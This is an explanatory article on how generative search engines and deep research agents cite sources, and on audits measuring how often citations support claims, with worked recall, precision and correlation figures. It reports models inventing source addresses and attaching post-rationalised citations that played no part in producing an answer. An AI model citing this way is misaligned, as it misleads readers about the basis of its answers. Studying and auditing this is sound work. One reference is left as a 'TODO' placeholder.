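# How raters and readers trust cited AI answers without checking the sources

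## What a cited answer is and how its citations are judged

A cited answer is text that a language model generates in reply to a question, with markers or links to sources for its statements. Generative search engines, such as ChatGPT with web search, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, retrieve web pages and use them to write cited answers. Instead of reading through a list of pages, as with an ordinary search engine, the user gets a finished answer and can follow its citations to check a sentence against its source.

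Three questions about a cited answer are easy to confuse: whether the source supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether anyone checked the source. A source can support a false claim because sources can be wrong. A source check means opening the cited source and comparing it with the claim, so clicking the link or hovering over the marker alone doesn't count. Whether the claim is supported or true doesn't depend on whether anyone has done this check.

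### From the question to the marker

Google's developer documentation describes five steps in how Gemini answers with Google Search. First, the user sends a prompt. Second, the model determines whether a search could improve the answer. Third, if so, it generates one or more search queries and runs them. Fourth, it processes the results and writes a response. Fifth, the system returns the text with annotations, each of which links a span of the answer, marked by its start and end characters, to a web address. Other systems follow much the same steps, and a citation can go wrong at nearly every one.

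Systems differ most visibly in whether they search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Without a search, the answer relies on what the model learned in training, and there is no retrieved page to cite. Searching does not always improve the answer. On the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, factuality scores (out of 5) rose from 2.81 without search to 3.50 with it for GPT-5.3-chat, but fell from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That drop is small, and the scores came from a language model acting as judge, which differed from human raters by more than a point in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

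The search queries are rarely the user's own words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded traces of ChatGPT's web searches in several settings. With GPT-5.3 Instant, an average answer involved about one query, 19 main candidate pages and between five and six cited pages; with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 12 queries, 74 candidates and eight citations. In the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant runs whose queries they could observe, no query matched the question exactly, and about two thirds of the runs for Chinese questions searched only in English. A rewritten query that misses the point of the question brings in pages on a related subject. The candidate pages also vary between runs. When the researchers put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant twenty times, 41% of the candidate addresses appeared in only one run.

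Next the system has to fetch each page and extract its text. *Generative engine optimization* is the practice of getting pages into such answers, and *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) classifies the reasons pages go uncited. In 23.6% of the cases the cause is technical, meaning that the page needs JavaScript to display, blocks automated visitors, or yields mostly menus and boilerplate. As a result, the best source may never reach the model, and the answer may rely on a weaker one.

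The model then writes the answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reproduces a typical instruction, which tells the model to use only the search results provided, put a numbered citation immediately after every sentence, and cite results that fully support all the information in the sentence. The model generates the citation markers as text, just as it generates the words around them, and the instruction doesn't guarantee that it complied.

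An answer can also draw on material it doesn't cite. According to OpenAI's documentation, the list of pages consulted is often longer than the list of citations, and Amani and colleagues found claims that rested on retrieved but uncited pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed commercial questions, mostly about home internet in the United States, through the engines' APIs. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page, which suggests they came from the model's parameters.

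### The support test

Most work on citation quality takes its standard of support from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls it "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence is attributable to the source passage the system offers for it if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to [the passage], [the sentence]", interpreting the sentence as of a stated time.

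One of their examples is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system answers "he was 25 years old". That sentence is unclear without the conversation, so the test applies to a version that can stand alone: George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" was released. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this version, even though the hearer has to calculate his age from the dates.

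Because the test permits this sort of inference, competent people can disagree about whether a source supports an answer. Suppose a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer states that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output. The annotators first decided, without seeing the source, whether they could understand the output. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first turned out to be crucial for strictness, since people tend to fill the gaps in a vague sentence when they can see the missing context. Misleading wording, missing context and slightly altered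 details all count as failures of support.

The test does not assess whether P is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging factuality and left the quality of sources to other measures. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) do the same in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They take the term *verifiability* from Wikipedia, whose rule of that name requires the provided sources to fully support each statement. An answer is verifiable to the extent that a reader could confirm each statement from the source cited for it. If a fan page misprinted the year of Harrison's album as 1969, an answer that repeated 1969 and linked to that page would be verifiable but false. An answer with the correct year would still be unverifiable if it had no citation.

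### Kinds of failure

The most basic failure is citing a source that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited. It classed a dead address as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, held a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it held none. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system. The split is approximate, because a real page that the archive never captured also counts as hallucinated. For four OpenAI models, every dead address was classed as hallucinated, which suggests that the models wrote the addresses without retrieving them. These models were older than the one Chen and Koudas replayed, so the two findings need not conflict.

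A developer can prevent invented sources by having software extract each cited passage from documents the developer supplies. Anthropic's *Citations* feature works this way, which guarantees that each citation points to a real place in one of those documents. The sentence beside the citation may still claim more than the passage supports.

A source that exists can still fail to support the claim. It may be irrelevant, support only part of the claim, or contradict it. Support is partial when, for example, the page confirms that a drug lowers blood pressure but the answer adds "without side effects". Some evaluators label these cases separately. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes the AttrScore labels, which include "attributable", "extrapolatory" (the claim goes further than the source) and "contradictory". *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong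 and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale that covers claims that drop a critical qualifier or reverse the direction of a finding. An LLM judge applied the scale to 761,495 pairs of citing sentence and source. Readers have to check the source to tell whether it supports or contradicts the claim, because the citation looks the same on the screen either way.

Checking a cited source won't expose an error if the source supports the same false claim. Only a second source or prior knowledge will. Seo and colleagues address this problem indirectly by scoring whether the type of source suits the subject. For example, a personal wellness blog may match a medical claim word for word and still be weak evidence for it.

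A subtler fault is that a citation can pass the support test even though the model didn't use the document to produce the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes such citations as post-rationalised, meaning that the model already has the answer in its parameters and attaches a document that agrees with it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) detects these cases by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and their titles, then generating the answer again. If the new answer gives the false date, the model used the passages; if it repeats the original date, the claim came from the model's parameters.

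Rewarding correct answers in training does not seem to reduce post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with their base models on four datasets. Eleven of the twelve differences were indistinguishable from zero, and the twelfth was an increase of 3.0 percentage points in post-rationalisation. A reader who only wants to confirm a claim can still use a post-rationalised citation that supports it, but the citation is poor evidence of how the answer arose.

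### Recall, precision and F1

Most audits score a whole answer with two measures that Liu and colleagues introduced in their 2023 audit of four generative search engines. The researchers treat each sentence as one statement and require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exclude sentences about the system itself and questions to the user.

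Citation recall = statements that their cited sources fully support ÷ statements that need a source

Citation precision = (full supports + partial supports that count) ÷ all citations

A citation that partly supports a sentence counts only if the sentence's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, and a system should not lose marks for combining them.

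Each measure guards against a way of gaming the other. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and dismal precision. An answer with one impeccable citation and nine bare sentences would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.1. The usual summary is therefore their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

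For the answer with nine bare sentences F1 is 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55.

Take an answer of four sentences, all of which need a source.

| Sentence | Its citations | Full support for the sentence? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one, which supports it fully | yes | 1 |
| Second | two, each partial, which support it jointly | yes | 2 |
| Third | one, irrelevant | no | 0 |
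| Fourth | none | no | 0 |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6. If the second sentence lost one of its two sources, the other would support it only partially and would no longer count, so recall would drop to 1/4, precision to 1/3 and F1 to about 0.29.

The measures are coarse in places. A source that contradicts a claim scores zero, the same as an irrelevant one. A sentence with four of its five claims supported fails, just like a sentence with no support. Because both measures depend on the support test, an answer made up of false statements copied accurately from unreliable pages can reach an F1 of 1.

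### Readers, raters and reward models

Readers use cited answers for their own purposes. Raters, paid or volunteer, give judgements that are used to evaluate or train a model. A rater may score one answer, for instance on how helpful and informative it seems (its perceived utility), or choose between two answers to the same question (a preference vote).

Preference votes matter beyond the single comparison because developers train reward models on them. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the score, and developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly. The link between scores and votes is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which *TODO* (2024), a paper on preference training, traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

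P(A wins the vote over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. For that reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a score is a learned preference signal and cannot serve as a probability that the answer is correct.

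The formula also rests on assumptions that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), often fail in practice. It assumes that a single number captures everything raters care about and that it makes no difference which rater cast a vote. Neither the formula nor the training procedure accounts for whether raters checked the sources. Suppose that raters who open no sources choose the answer with more citations 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise alike. The fitted reward model will then score that answer one point higher, whether or not the cited pages support its claims.

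## The 2023 audit that found useful-looking answers with weak citations

Between late February and late March 2023, when generative search engines were still new, Liu and colleagues audited four commercial systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). They put 1,450 queries to each system and kept the first complete reply. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither yet cited sources in its answers. Three of the systems answered almost every query, but NeevaAI, which displayed its answer within an ordinary page of search results, gave none for 22.7% of them.

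The systems have changed since the audit, but people still cite its figures. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes them as evidence that you can't tell from the number of citations whether an answer has adequate support.

Nearly half of the queries, 700, came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of past Google searches matched with answers from Wikipedia. The rest were essay questions from the entrance exam for Oxford's All Souls College, debate topics written by a language model, how-to searches based on WikiHow titles, and old and new questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers submitted the new Reddit questions as soon as people posted them, before a search engine could index the thread and copy its replies.

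### Usefulness first, citations afterwards

The 34 annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had passed a qualification round of five practice answers, and the researchers sent individual feedback to correct misunderstandings.

An annotator first saw the query and the answer with its citations removed, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the answer was "fluent and cohesive" and that it was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". The second screen restored the citations, and the annotator unticked any sentence that needed no source. The annotator checked the sources only in the third step, comparing each remaining sentence with the pages cited for it, judging whether each page gave full, partial or no support, and pasting in the shortest passage that justified the judgment. Annotating an answer with citations took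 about four minutes in total.

The utility ratings measure how useful an answer looked to annotators who had not yet seen its citations. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an annotator found the sources satisfactory. It also can't reflect a preference for answers with many citations, because the annotator didn't know how many there were.

To measure agreement, the researchers had three annotators judge each of 250 randomly chosen answers. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94.6% of decisions about whether a sentence needed a source, 82.0% about whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2% about whether a sentence had full support. They agreed on 88.5% of fluency ratings and 86.4% of utility ratings, after the researchers merged the five-point scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. When nearly everyone gives high marks,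 as happened here, two annotators will often match even if they weighed the answer differently. Support judgements are harder to match by chance, but a second annotator would still have changed nearly one in five of them. Only one annotator judged each answer outside the sample of 250.

### Results by system and by question

The annotators rated the answers highly, with mean scores of 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for perceived utility. But on average, the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed a source, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

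| System | Fluency | Perceived utility | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 57.6 |

The average recall of 51.5% is the plain mean of the four systems' scores. It doesn't represent any one of them, because YouChat, which left most of its sentences without adequate citation, pulls it down. The other three average 65.0%. Popular accounts also tended to overstate what the figure showed. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in 2023 that about half of the statements "have no supportive citations". Some of those statements did have a citation that supported part of the claim, but the recall measure counts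 partial support as a failure.

Scores also varied with the question. The table gives averages across the four systems for seven of the twelve types of query.

| Type of query | Example | Utility | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essay question | Should wealth be inheritable? | 4.38 | 44.3 | 67.8 |
| Debate topic | Should controversial opinions be censored on social media? | 4.43 | 47.9 | 70.3 |
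| New Reddit question | where does the deleted data go | 4.39 | 46.0 | 71.3 |
| How-to search | age paper using tea | 4.48 | 52.5 | 78.7 |
| Google search, short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph | what is the queen of spain's name | 4.62 | 65.9 | 81.5 |
| Google search, short answer in a Wikipedia list | who played guitar on i want you she's so heavy | 4.68 | 63.5 | 76.4 |
| Google search that needs a Wikipedia table, no short answer | where does copa airlines fly in the united states | 4.49 | 47.1 | 71.1 |

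Recall varied more than precision. Liu and colleagues suggest that recall depends on whether the search finds a page that answers the question. If it doesn't, the system adds sentences that no cited page supports. Essay questions are the clearest case, since few web pages settle questions such as whether wealth should be inheritable. YouChat's recall on essay questions was 3.2%, while perplexity.ai's reached 85.3% on Google searches with a short answer in a list.

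Fluency was lowest, at 4.36, on questions that required combining facts. For example, when asked how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child, a system might find her career total and the group's first award but no page with the answer. It would then often string together related statements from different pages.

The audit also collected only one reply per query, so it could not measure how stable the citations were. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that neither this audit nor the citation benchmarks that followed it examined whether a system cites the same sources when someone repeats the query. Much of the variation between runs should average out over more than a thousand answers per system, but any single answer could easily have scored differently on another run.

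### Four points and a correlation of −0.96

The audit's most striking claim is that citation precision and perceived utility were inversely correlated, with r = −0.96. A correlation of −1 means that one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The audit's figure is close to −1, but it is based on only four system averages, too few to establish a general law. The calculation is short enough to repeat.

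Mean precision is 74.45 and mean utility 4.50. For each system, subtract the mean from its two scores and multiply the differences:

| System | Precision minus mean | Utility minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | +15.05 | −0.16 | −2.408 |
| NeevaAI | −2.45 | −0.02 | +0.049 |
| perplexity.ai | −1.75 | +0.06 | −0.105 |
| YouChat | −10.85 | +0.12 | −1.302 |

The products sum to −3.766. The squared differences sum to 353.29 for precision and 0.044 for utility, so

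r = −3.766 ÷ √(353.29 × 0.044) = −3.766 ÷ 3.943 ≈ −0.96

The correlation comes almost entirely from Bing Chat, which had the highest citation precision and the lowest utility, and YouChat, which had the lowest precision and the highest utility. NeevaAI and perplexity.ai are near the middle on both measures and hardly affect it. The four systems' utility scores differ by at most 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale.

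Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to about −0.78. If precision and utility were unrelated and normally distributed, three systems would still show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 43% of the time. For four systems and a correlation of −0.96, the chance is between 4% and 5%, which is suggestive but thin support for a general rule about generative search.

The correlation between citation recall and utility depends even more on a single system. It is −0.53 across all four systems but +0.96 without YouChat, which would support the opposite conclusion, that people find the better-cited systems more useful.

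Liu and colleagues write that "the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations", but even a secure correlation between system averages can't establish this. Each system's most helpful answers might also be its best-cited ones, even though Bing Chat's citations were more precise overall than YouChat's and its answers were less liked.

In the published averages for the twelve types of query, precision and utility correlate at +0.74, so the types that drew more useful answers also drew more accurate citations. The correlation is also positive within every system: +0.25 for Bing Chat, +0.37 for NeevaAI, +0.77 for perplexity.ai and +0.68 for YouChat. An easy question probably improves both scores, since a page that contains the answer helps the system write a good reply and cite it properly, so the correlation isn't evidence that accurate citations make an answer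 seem useful. A proper test would compare answers to the same question, or at least use single answers instead of averages. Liu and colleagues released their annotations for each answer, so the data for such a test exist.

The correlation also doesn't show why annotators gave the marks they did. They had not seen the citations, so they can't have been rewarding inaccurate ones or penalising accurate ones. Bing Chat's answers seemed a little less useful because of something in the text itself.

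### Copying as the explanation

Liu and colleagues propose that the cause was copying. A web page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, so a system that copies will score well on precision. But the page was written for another purpose, so the copied sentence may not answer the question. A system that departs from its sources can write something more relevant, but is more likely to make claims the sources don't contain.

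The audit's main example is an All Souls question: "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" Ordinary search results for this question are about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied statements from such pages and cited them correctly, so its citation precision was high, but its answer was about biological evolution instead of the evolution of society.

For a broader test, the researchers measured how closely each generated sentence resembled the passage an annotator had pasted in as evidence. They used BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. When a sentence had several citations, they used the closest match.

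| System | BLEU | BERTScore | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 78.8 | 89.5 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 69.2 | 72.7 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 72.0 | 63.6 |

BLEU and BERTScore each correlate with precision at 0.80, but this result too depends on Bing Chat. Without it, the correlations fall to −0.41 for BLEU and −0.35 for BERTScore. Perplexity.ai copied least, yet it ranked second in precision, behind Bing Chat, and second in utility, behind YouChat. The similarity scores measure how closely a system followed its sources when its citations gave support. They don't measure how often it strayed, because they leave out citations that gave no support and so had no evidence to compare.

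The results by query type weakly support the explanation. If copying hurts usefulness mainly where no page answers the question, Bing Chat should trail YouChat by more on open-ended questions than on factual ones. The gap in utility did average 0.35 of a point on the essay, debate, Reddit and how-to questions, compared with 0.21 on the Google searches. Among the exceptions were Google searches that a Wikipedia paragraph answers at length, where the gap was 0.37 even though copying should have worked well.

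So the explanation is plausible for Bing Chat but unproven for the four systems as a group. They differed in their models, search results, reply length and much else, and any of these differences could have affected both scores. A test of copying alone would have to keep the question and sources the same and change only how closely the answer follows the sources.

### The same sources, rewritten by degrees

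Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, ran an experiment of this kind. For each query they prepared answers at five distances from the sources:

- **Extractive:** a list of passages from the sources, much like the results of a search engine.
- **Quoted:** exact quotations joined by a few connecting words.
- **Paraphrased:** the same information in new words, with nothing added or removed.
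- **Entailed:** a rewrite that may leave things out and draw conclusions, provided that the quotations imply everything it states.
- **Abstractive:** a rewrite that may also add claims from outside the quotations.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer ten times from the source passages, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were in quotation marks. GPT-4 then produced the other three rewrites from the quoted answer, without seeing the passages again, so all of them used the same evidence. For comparison, the researchers added two systems that attach citations after the answer is written. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool looked for supporting passages. The other was Google Gemini in August and September 2024, with citations from its "double-check response" feature.

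The 480 queries came from four sets: Google searches, Google searches with an instruction to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and consumer health questions. Thirty-one annotators took part. They rated fluency and utility on answers without citation markers, as in the 2023 audit, but used a scale of 1 to 3.

Perceived utility rose as the answers moved away from the wording of the sources. Worledge and colleagues report an increase of "over 200%" from the extractive answers to GPT-4's answers from memory. That can't be a rise in the average rating, because a jump from the lowest mark on this scale to the highest is exactly 200%, so the ordering is safer to rely on than the size of the increase. Their results for queries whose quoted answer fell short of the top mark for utility are easier to interpret. For those queries, the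 paraphrased version earned the top mark in 65.4% of cases and the entailed version in 89.6%.

Copying text from sources made the quoted answers less useful in ways that varied with the type of question. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four statements about the films and their directors but no verdict, while the entailed answer began with "No". Among the less useful quoted answers to questions of this type, 52.5% supplied the premises without the conclusion. For health questions the usual fault was excessive length (80%), and for the third-grader questions it was unsuitable style (71.8%), since few web pages on topics such as church government are written for eight-year-olds. Paraphrasing fixed the style but not the length. Quoted answers averaged 57 words, paraphrased ones 60 and entailed ones 33.

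This supports half of the copying explanation. With the evidence held constant, close copying makes answers seem less useful. The other half, that making answers more useful makes their citations less accurate, had less support. Precision stayed between 95% and 100% in all the versions built from the chosen quotations, though the measure was more lenient than in 2023 because a citation passed if it supported at least one claim in the sentence. Full support for whole sentences, which corresponds to citation recall, declined gradually and then fell steeply in the two systems that added citations afterwards.

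| Version | Sentences with full support | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added afterwards | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini, "double-check response" | 15% | 1.00 |

Annotators rated the entailed answers and Gemini's about equally fluent and useful, yet 85% of the sentences in the entailed answers were fully supported, compared with 15% in Gemini's. Readers therefore can't infer the quality of the citations from how useful an answer seems, and developers don't have to trade usefulness for good citations. The difference in support came largely from the method. The experimental system chose its quotations before it wrote, whereas Gemini could find sources for sentences it had already written. The experimental method was slow and expensive, and Worledge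 and colleagues warn that commercial systems, which must answer quickly, may not match its results.

The type of failure also changed. In Gemini's answers, 83.8% of the sentences without full support had no citation, which a reader can notice without opening a source. In the entailed answers, 67.0% of the failures had an accurate citation that covered only part of the sentence, and an annotator could find these only by reading the source.

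### How long a check takes

Annotators took longer to check answers that were reworded more freely from their sources. Worledge and colleagues timed how long an annotator needed to decide whether a sentence's citations fully supported it. They divided each time by the same person's average for quoted sentences to remove differences in reading speed. No annotator judged citations in more than one version of the answer to the same query. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer than quoted ones, though they contained the same information. Sentences from the answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory took about three times as long as quoted ones.

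Having more citations to read explains only part of the increase in checking time. Gemini's sentences never had more than one citation each, yet they took longer to check than those of any version built from the quotations. Errors don't explain the rest, because the times rose in the same way when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences. Comparing a reworded claim with its source is more work than recognising a quotation. An entailed answer had little more than half the words of a quoted one, but checking the whole answer took about as long or longer.

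Quoted sentences had another advantage because the instructions assured annotators that every quotation matched its source word for word. Annotators only had to check whether the context changed the quotation's meaning. The software that built the answers ensured the match. A reader of an ordinary chatbot's answer has no such guarantee and would have to compare the wording of any quotations too.

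These times were also all measured under favourable conditions. The source passage appeared beside the sentence, with the relevant words highlighted, and the annotators were paid to read it. Someone using a search engine that cites a whole web page must first open the page and find the passage, which these times don't include.

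## How often citations support their claims in later systems

Since 2023, web search has become common in chatbots, and developers have added deep research agents, which run many searches for a single request and write a long report with citations. Across audits of these systems from 2025 and 2026, the share of citations that failed to support their claims ranged from 6% to 76%. The results vary partly because the systems differ and partly because the audits differed in what they counted and who judged it.

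### Deep research reports

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 130 questions from two existing collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They ran each model in their own research agent, which could search the web and had instructions on how to format citations and how much to search. They did not test the research products that the models' developers sell.

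Software paired each sentence of a report with its citations, fetched the cited pages and applied three tests. The first checked whether the link opened. In the second, an LLM judge decided whether the page and the sentence were on the same topic. In the third, the judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page, and failed the citation if the page contradicted them, didn't mention them or left the matter uncertain. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

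| Model | Link opens (%) | Page on topic (%) | Page supports the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
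| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

A reader who clicked a citation from GPT-5.4 would nearly always reach a page on the right subject, but if the judge's ratings were correct, the page would support the cited sentence less than half the time. A quick look at the page therefore gives little protection, because the page will usually be on topic even when it doesn't support the sentence.

The failure rates may be too high because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own. Writers often cite this way, but a citation may have been for the last sentence only, in which case the earlier sentences were counted as failures. The rates may also be uncertain because the researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but did not publish how often they agreed with it.

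The number of questions behind each figure is also unclear. One model produced a report with valid citations for 83.3% of questions, two did so for 93.3%, and another did so for 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives these percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do, so each model may have answered fewer than 130 questions.

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the models with seven different caps on tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a search or a page fetch), ranging from 2 to 150. For GPT-5.4, the share of citations with factual support fell from 78.6% with a cap of two calls to 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The average fall across the two models was 42 percentage points. At every cap, over 92% of links still opened and led to relevant pages.

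The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages mixes up which page each fact came from. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Its samples may also have been small. At a cap of 50 calls, for example, Claude's scores of 61.2% for facts and 98.0% for links match 30 and 48 citations out of 49.

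Other tests of deep research agents have produced better scores. DeepResearch Bench found citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to Rao and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues tested newer models, partly on questions from that benchmark, but none scored above 77%. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different agents, judges and rules for matching sentences to sources, so the lower scores don't show that newer models cite worse.

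### What expert users noticed about sources

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) began with complaints from users, whereas most audits begin with faults that researchers expect to find. The complaints came from an earlier usability study, *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues), in which experts in fields such as meteorology, medicine and human-computer interaction used generative search engines for technical questions and contested ones.

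The participants found claims with no citation and citations that misattributed or misinterpreted a source. They noticed that the engines listed more sources than they used and that some of those sources were redundant. They didn't always trust the sources an engine chose, and missed being able to search, select and filter for themselves. Verifying the sources also meant extra work for them. The study identified 16 weaknesses in all. A study of this kind can show that these faults occur and that experts notice them, but not how common they are.

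To find out how often these problems occur, Venkit and colleagues turned the complaints into eight measures and applied them to nine public search and research products, with results as of 27 August 2025. Of the 303 questions they used, 135 came from the usability study's participants and 168 were debate questions, often phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Browser scripts collected the answers from the products' own websites, so this audit is closer to what readers see than one that uses a custom-built agent.

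For every answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it, according to an LLM judge that read the full text of each page. By comparing the grids, they could distinguish claims that no listed source supported from claims that cited the wrong source even though another on the list supported them.

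| Product | Listed sources never cited (%) | Relevant statements no listed source supports (%) | Citations that support their statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 51.7 | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5 deep research | 0.0 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat deep research | 66.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 57.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 32.6 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 14.5 | 53.6 | 50.3 |

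The other three products were the ordinary search modes of Perplexity, You.com and Bing Chat, where between 40% and 68% of citations supported their statements. GPT-5's two modes differed from each other by far more than most pairs of companies did. With web search alone, fewer than a third of its citations supported their statements, compared with nearly four fifths in deep research mode. A figure for "GPT-5" or "ChatGPT" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which mode was tested.

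Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per report. If 58% of those were accurate, a typical report had three or four accurate citations. But the judge classed only 22.5% of the statements as relevant, about seven per report, and found support for 2.5% of those, or about one statement in every six reports. Both results can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, even though it had been told that sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem. For Gemini, the table gives citation accuracy as 50.3%, but the accompanying text gives 40.3%. The difference between GPT-5's two modes is too large for errors of this size to explain, but the figure of 97.5% for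 Perplexity's unsupported statements is doubtful.

### Answers about the news

The largest recent audit with human judges was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", between 24 May and 10 June 2025. At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash.

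The journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They judged its accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. An issue was "significant" if it could have a material effect, for instance by misleading a reader about the facts. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

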